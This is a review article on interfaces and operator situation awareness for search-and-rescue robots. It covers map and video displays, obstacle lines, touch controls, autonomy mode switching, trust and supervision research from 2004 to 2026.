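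A third experiment tested whether people benefit from having both a map and video. In simulated mazes with the 2-D interface, 24 people were fastest with the map alone, and adding video slowed them down. When 21 people used it in a real university corridor, video was much more useful than the map, but having both was no faster than video alone. With the 3-D interface, the combination was as good as the map alone in simulation and better than either one in the corridor. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that people must divide their attention between the map and video when they are in separate windows, but that the two complement each other when they appear in the same scene.

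The 3-D interface kept its advantage when communications were delayed. Eighteen people finished simulated mazes 27% faster with it than with the 2-D interface when there was no delay, and 19% faster when there was a one-second delay. They did about as well with the 3-D interface as with the 2-D interface when the 2-D interface had half a second less delay.

The camera experiment is probably the most relevant to rescue. Museum visitors, 44 in each of four groups, looked for flags at the ends of side corridors. With the 2-D interface, a movable camera saved no time over a fixed one (250 seconds against 249). People stopped at each junction, turned the camera to look, turned it back and drove on. With the 3-D interface, the movable camera cut the time from 181 seconds to 157 and collisions from 4.1 to 0.6. People generally kept moving and didn't always recentre the camera.

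The results were weaker when people searched a real building. Eighteen people looked for objects hidden among piles of cardboard and polystyrene, and the interfaces did not differ significantly in completion time or the number of objects found. The only reported gain was in the time spent identifying each object, which was 40.0 seconds compared with 44.5. In a simulated cave, the same people found more places with the 3-D interface, 21.1 in six minutes compared with 18.1.

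All the courses were flat and indoors. The laser scanned a single plane a few inches above the floor, and in the simulations the mapping software received perfect information. A rubble pile offers neither a flat surface nor perfect information, and a robot is most likely to slip and spoil its map there. The experiments make a strong case for combining map and video in one scene, at least on level floors. Nearly all the comparisons gave both interfaces a map, so they don't show that maps are better than video. They also did not include the Lowell interface.

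### Version 3: lines around the robot

Lowell's next version was somewhat closer to the map-centric design. It replaced the coloured boxes with an extended form of zoom mode, which showed obstacles as lines on all sides of a scale model of the robot, with marks every quarter of a metre. The lines in front came from the laser, and those at the sides and rear came from the sonar. Operators could look straight down on the model or see it in perspective, and the panel still rotated with the camera.

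Eighteen people, none of them rescue experts, compared the lines with the old boxes and with boxes that also displayed the distance in metres. They drove the robot along a single path and back, through gaps that in places left only three centimetres on either side. The researchers allowed only teleoperation, since safe mode would have prevented many of the collisions they wanted to count.

People averaged 6.00 collisions with the lines, 7.61 with the numbered boxes and 8.78 with the plain boxes. The lines led to significantly fewer collisions than either kind of box, but adding numbers to the boxes did not significantly reduce collisions. The numbers also slowed people down, with runs taking 635 seconds, compared with 508 for plain boxes and 495 for lines.

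The researchers' explanation was that a driver using exact distances in a narrow gap has to read several changing numbers, remember which side each refers to and work out whether the robot will fit, while lines show the gap directly. They thought the plain boxes were quick because people ignored them, since nearly all the boxes were red for most of the run. The researchers did not measure mental effort separately, but their explanation fits both the times and the collisions. Eleven people preferred the lines, six the numbers and one the plain boxes, and some wanted the numbers added to the lines.

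Keyes and colleagues also write that runs were significantly faster with the lines than with either alternative. Their figures don't support this for the plain boxes, where the difference was 13 seconds and times varied by hundreds of seconds. It is safer to conclude that the lines reduced collisions without slowing the runs. The benefit may be smaller in a real search, because these drivers had no victims to look for and could give the distance panel more attention. Three people liked the lines least because unsteady sonar readings made the lines flutter.

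Drury and colleagues had predicted that the Lowell and Idaho designs would converge, and they partly did. The two groups came to agree on how to show the space next to the robot, but not on what should fill most of the screen. The panel in Lowell's Version 3 closely resembles the display in Nielsen and colleagues' first experiment, which drew current sensor readings around a model of the robot without a stored map. Both designs line up the video with the obstacles around the robot, though Lowell kept the video still and rotated the obstacles, while Idaho kept the scene still and moved the video. Lowell also kept its large video picture in the centre of the screen and the building map in a separate panel, and Keyes and colleagues were still arguing for a video-centric design in 2010.

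### Version 4: a touch table

Version 4 kept the display almost unchanged but replaced the joystick and keyboard with a DiamondTouch, a multi-touch table. Operators drove with a joystick drawn on the surface. They could also press the mode buttons and move the speed control directly, whereas Version 3 had only displayed those settings. The study therefore tested the controls and provides little evidence about which information improves operators' awareness.

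Six trained rescue workers used both versions. With the joystick, they explored an average of 376 square feet (35 square metres), found 5.0 victims and had 1.54 collisions. With the table, the averages were 373 square feet, 5.7 victims and 1.92 collisions. None of these differences was significant. Six people are too few to confirm that performance was the same, although Keyes and colleagues say they did so. The study could have detected a very large drop in performance and found none, which was a reasonable result for a first attempt with controls that nobody had yet adapted to touch.

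The table may be easier to learn. Five of the six participants asked a total of eight questions about the joystick version during their runs, while one asked two questions about the table. Participants also rated the table higher for ease of learning and efficiency, though none of these differences reached significance. But the robot sometimes didn't receive the gesture to recentre the camera, and participants had to keep repeating it without knowing what had gone wrong.

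## Supervising robots that drive partly by themselves, 2004 to 2026

In *Where am I?*, their 2004 usability study, Yanco and Drury found that operators had difficulty maintaining situation awareness when the robot was in autonomous mode. Operators who don't have to steer should have more attention for the search, but they may know less about what is around the robot, because steering is one of the ways they learn it.

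The operators spent an average of 30% of their time solely on gaining or regaining situation awareness, which would come to six minutes of a 20-minute contest run. Drury and colleagues later described operators stopping everything else to do this, even during an urgent search. The 30% excludes whatever operators learned while driving, so it understates their total effort.

Autonomy wouldn't necessarily reduce the time operators spend keeping track of a robot. Yanco and Drury's earlier classification of robots, which Drury and colleagues summarise, measures autonomy as the percentage of time a robot works on its own and intervention as the percentage of time a person must control it. A robot could score high on autonomy and low on intervention even if its operator spent most of the run watching it or trying to find out where it had gone.

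Operators in the 2004 study also knew less about the space behind the robot than about the front and sides, which fits the rear collisions in the contests. They did not use the automatically generated maps to gain SA. This is a bigger problem for supervisors than for drivers, because a supervisor who hasn't followed every turn needs another way to find out where the robot went. The operators might have used a clearer map more.

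In their review of the AAAI contests, Yanco and Drury summarised the result as "users lose situation awareness after extended periods of autonomy". Shorter periods may be enough. In 2002, Team B's operator became confused after the robot had only driven itself out of a tight spot, although the sideways camera contributed at least as much to the confusion.

### Better results with the robot in charge

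Research at the Idaho National Laboratory suggested the opposite in the same year. *I call shotgun!* (2004) reports a study of more than 100 novices using a search and rescue robot. The study compared having the robot assist a human driver with having the person assist while the robot drove. People did better when the robot drove, and best when they concentrated on the search and gave it only occasional directions.

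In the later comparison of the Lowell and Idaho interfaces, one rescue worker described the problem that this arrangement avoids, which is that driving uses up the attention an operator needs for the mission. He said he had lost sight of the victims he was meant to find because "I'm just trying to navigate".

The Idaho result is consistent with Yanco and Drury's. A team can perform better while its human member knows less, as long as the robot can handle the task. The operator's lack of awareness causes problems when the robot gets stuck or misses something and the operator has to take over. Novices also have the most to gain from autonomy because they are likely to drive badly, while a skilled driver would give up more by letting the robot steer.

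### Why competitors preferred to steer

The AAAI competitors were skilled drivers of their own robots. Most found teleoperation more practical because the rules did not reward autonomy, but Yanco and Drury suggest that they also chose it because driving involved the operator in everything the robot did. Since the runs were short, the operator could build a mental model of the arena and had less need for a map from the system.

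Yanco and Drury offered this only as a possibility, and the contests couldn't test it. It would also apply less well to a search lasting several hours, when a tired operator might forget the early part of the route. To make autonomy more useful in the contests, they suggested a period of "radio drop out", when operators could send no commands and only autonomous robots could keep searching.

The autonomy of the time was probably also part of the reason. Team J's robots drove themselves throughout the 2004 contest, with computer vision as their only sensor. They found eight victims in six runs and received one minor penalty. Team C, which relied mainly on teleoperation that year, also received one minor penalty but found 18 victims. Team J's robots covered only about half as much ground, 271 square feet (25 square metres) per run compared with 529. They avoided trouble about as well as a good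 driver but explored too little of the arena to compete.

In 2002, Team B's operator could choose among autonomy modes, and he switched about 20 times a run, or roughly once a minute. He could use each mode where it suited the terrain, but he had to keep track of which one was on. Team B had other handicaps that year, so it is impossible to say whether the switching hurt its performance.

In 2002, Team C's operator gave a robot the coordinates of a destination, and the robot avoided obstacles on the way. While it was moving, he could direct another one. Yanco, Drury and Scholtz found that he spent 7% of his navigation time giving commands when he used one robot and 13% when he used two, so commanding each robot took about the same share of that time in both cases.

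One person could have given commands to several robots, but knowing what they are all doing is harder. Yanco and Drury write that Team C's operator trusted the robots enough not to monitor one while commanding the other. That saves attention, but a robot that gets stuck while nobody is watching will stay stuck until the operator looks at it again. In the next two years, Team C kept its second robot as a backup.

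### Letting the robot suggest or change the mode

Team B's frequent switching seems to have been unusual. Baker and Yanco (2004) write in *Autonomy mode suggestions for improving human-robot interaction* that operators rarely changed modes, even when doing so would have improved their performance. Team B's operator belonged to the team that had built the system, so he probably knew better than most what each mode could do.

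Baker and Yanco's remedy was a method for a rescue robot to suggest a change of mode to its operator. The researchers were also interested in robots that changed modes themselves. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, lists as one aim finding the best way to switch autonomy levels, whether the robot or the person starts the switch.

A suggestion leaves the decision with the operator, who then knows that the mode has changed, but the operator has to notice an automatic switch. For example, if a robot changes from teleoperation to shared mode near debris, the operator might push the joystick forward, see the robot veer to one side, and conclude that a wheel has caught on something. The opposite change could be more dangerous, because the operator might drive at a wall expecting the robot to stop.

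People made this sort of mistake even without automatic switching. In the comparison of the Lowell and Idaho interfaces, Drury and colleagues recorded a participant who insisted that the robot could fit through a hole, not realizing that it was in safe mode, which was holding it back. Another knew that safe mode prevented collisions, but he couldn't see any obstacle and so didn't understand why he couldn't turn. The operator therefore needs to know which mode is on and what the robot has detected that is affecting its behavior.

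Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robot*, tested a system in which either the operator or the robot could change the level of autonomy. Operators had a lower workload and performed better on mentally demanding secondary tasks than when they had to make every change themselves. This is good evidence that automatic switching can relieve an operator, though the study did not test Baker and Yanco's suggestions.

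Chiou and colleagues' experiment with a physical robot also exposed two problems. The control system needs to account for the context in which it switches modes, and it can end up in a "conflict for control" with the operator. For example, an operator might select teleoperation to squeeze past an obstacle, but the system might classify this as poor driving and switch back, so the operator would have to struggle with the robot as well as the obstacle. If the system only suggests a switch, it avoids that conflict but takes some of the operator's attention each time.

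### How awareness and trust affect the choice of mode

The studies so far concern how autonomy affects situation awareness (SA). Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, including Yanco, studied the reverse in *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots* (2013). They ran two sets of experiments on how SA and the reliability of the automation affected the way people divided control between themselves and the robot.

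Participants with poor situation awareness used autonomy more, which is reasonable, since a person who can't tell what is around the robot can't steer it well. But their performance fell even when the automation was reliable. Desai and colleagues concluded that designers still need to build interfaces that provide good situation awareness.

Together with the 2004 result, this suggests a vicious cycle in which operators who lose track of the robot let it drive, and the longer it drives, the less they know about where it is. Neither study followed operators through the whole cycle, so this remains a guess. If it is right, an interface would need more than a button for changing modes. It would also need to help operators catch up before they take back control.

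Trust could also influence the choice. In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco summarises separate experiments from 2013 by Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, in which the robot's reliability changed during the run. Participants had to follow the correct path quickly without hitting anything while doing secondary tasks, and their pay depended on how well they did. Twelve people took part in the basic experiment, and another 16 in a version with feedback indicators on the screen.

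The researchers measured trust during the runs as well as afterwards. Early drops in reliability affected trust differently from drops in the middle or near the end. A questionnaire after a run can hide these effects, because people tend to give too much weight to the beginning and end of an experience.

Feedback made no difference to trust, but people with feedback divided control better between themselves and the robot. They also had a higher workload and switched modes more often. The groups were small, and the average age was 37 in the basic experiment and 22 in the one with feedback, so age may explain some of the differences. Still, the result suggests that trust is not a reliable measure of whether people use autonomy well.

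Yanco advises giving feedback only when the robot is failing, which should limit the extra workload. But this depends on the robot detecting that it is failing, since otherwise the operator gets no feedback, just as when all is well. Yanco describes a later project, SUCCESS, which studies how machines can assess their own past, present and future performance. Progress on that would make her advice much safer to follow.

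In *A Tale of Two Suggestions*, Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova (2020) studied what to tell an operator at a remote centre when a robot fails and calls for help. They divided 200 online participants among ten conditions, which varied whether people received a suggested diagnosis, a recommended action or both, and whether the advice contained errors. Recommended actions had a greater effect than suggested diagnoses.

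A mode suggestion is also a recommended action, so this is mildly encouraging for Baker and Yanco's approach. But a person can follow a recommendation without understanding the problem, and would be no better prepared if the recommendation was wrong. An operator responsible for a robot over a whole mission needs the diagnosis more than someone who answers one call.

Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, studied a way to keep people aware before anything fails, which they call "performative autonomy". The robot acts less independent than it is, for instance by asking for help it may not need. They used a simulation of Astrobee, a free-flying space robot. The idea addresses Yanco and Drury's concern about long periods of autonomy fairly directly, since a question gives the operator a reason to look, but answering it takes up some of the time that autonomy was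 meant to save.

### From the DARPA contest to robot teams

Yanco's group went on to study operators in a larger contest, the Robotics Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Yanco, Norton and colleagues analysed the 2013 Trials, and Norton and colleagues, including Yanco and Scholtz, analysed the 2015 Finals. Yanco lists both analyses under design principles for humanoid robots. The operator of a humanoid robot has more to keep track of than the driver of a wheeled one, including where the humanoid's hands and feet are.

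The method was similar to the one used at the rescue competitions. At the Finals, some observers watched the robots and noted incidents, while others watched the operators in the control room. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* that comparing the two records can identify failures of SA, because the observers know what is happening to the robot. They add that this method relies heavily on the observers' expertise. This was also a difficulty at RoboCup 2003, where coders missed incidents that their colleagues had spotted.

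Senaratne and colleagues question the assumption behind much SA research that operators should know as much as possible at all times. They interviewed 16 people who had worked repeatedly in human-robot teams, in a range of applications, and used the interviews to develop a framework that separates the awareness an operator has from the awareness the situation requires at that moment. An operator may need almost no awareness when a capable robot is in an easy place, but needs more when the ground gets harder or the robot reaches its limits.

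In their framework, a mismatch can occur when the operator loses awareness, gains it too late, or has awareness that is wrong or incomplete. The operator may also have too much awareness, which the researchers call "excess SA" and link to unnecessary overload. For example, an operator who keeps checking a robot that needs no help knows a great deal about it but may neglect another robot that is stuck.

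Drury and colleagues had already described the awareness an operator needs as depending on the robot's autonomy. The newer framework adds that this need changes from moment to moment during a mission, and that an interface can do harm by providing too much information. Interviews can reveal such problems but, like self-ratings, don't reliably measure how common they are.

"SA latency", the delay between a robot needing help and the operator realising it, is a more direct measure. Senaratne and colleagues describe earlier work that compared this delay with operators' eye movements to estimate SA continuously without interrupting the task. SA latency suits supervision better than a count of collisions, because a robot that stops safely and waits ten minutes for help loses search time without hitting anything.

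Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people with varying expertise in robotics to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four unknown tunnel environments. The robot chose its own way, and people intervened by giving it waypoints, or places to go. Team C's operator at AAAI in 2002 had used much the same kind of command, but he had to decide where each robot should search. Jiang and colleagues wanted to know how expertise affects the information people take in and their decisions to intervene.

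Better autonomy makes some of the early findings less important. The competitors preferred teleoperation at a time when few rescue robots had much autonomy. If a robot can explore and avoid obstacles by itself, its operator has less use for a rear-view picture or lines that show whether it will fit through a gap. Simulated tunnels are an easier test than real rubble, though, and an operator who has to free a robot from debris will still want to see its wheels.

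Yanco and Drury's finding that operators have difficulty catching up after their robots have been driving themselves has held up better. The problem reappears in Senaratne and colleagues' framework as awareness that comes too late for what the robot needs. Mode confusion will probably persist too, since a more capable robot can stop or change course for more reasons that its operator can't see. Yanco leaves open whether designers will always have to adapt their interfaces as robots become more autonomous or could eventually settle on a stable design.
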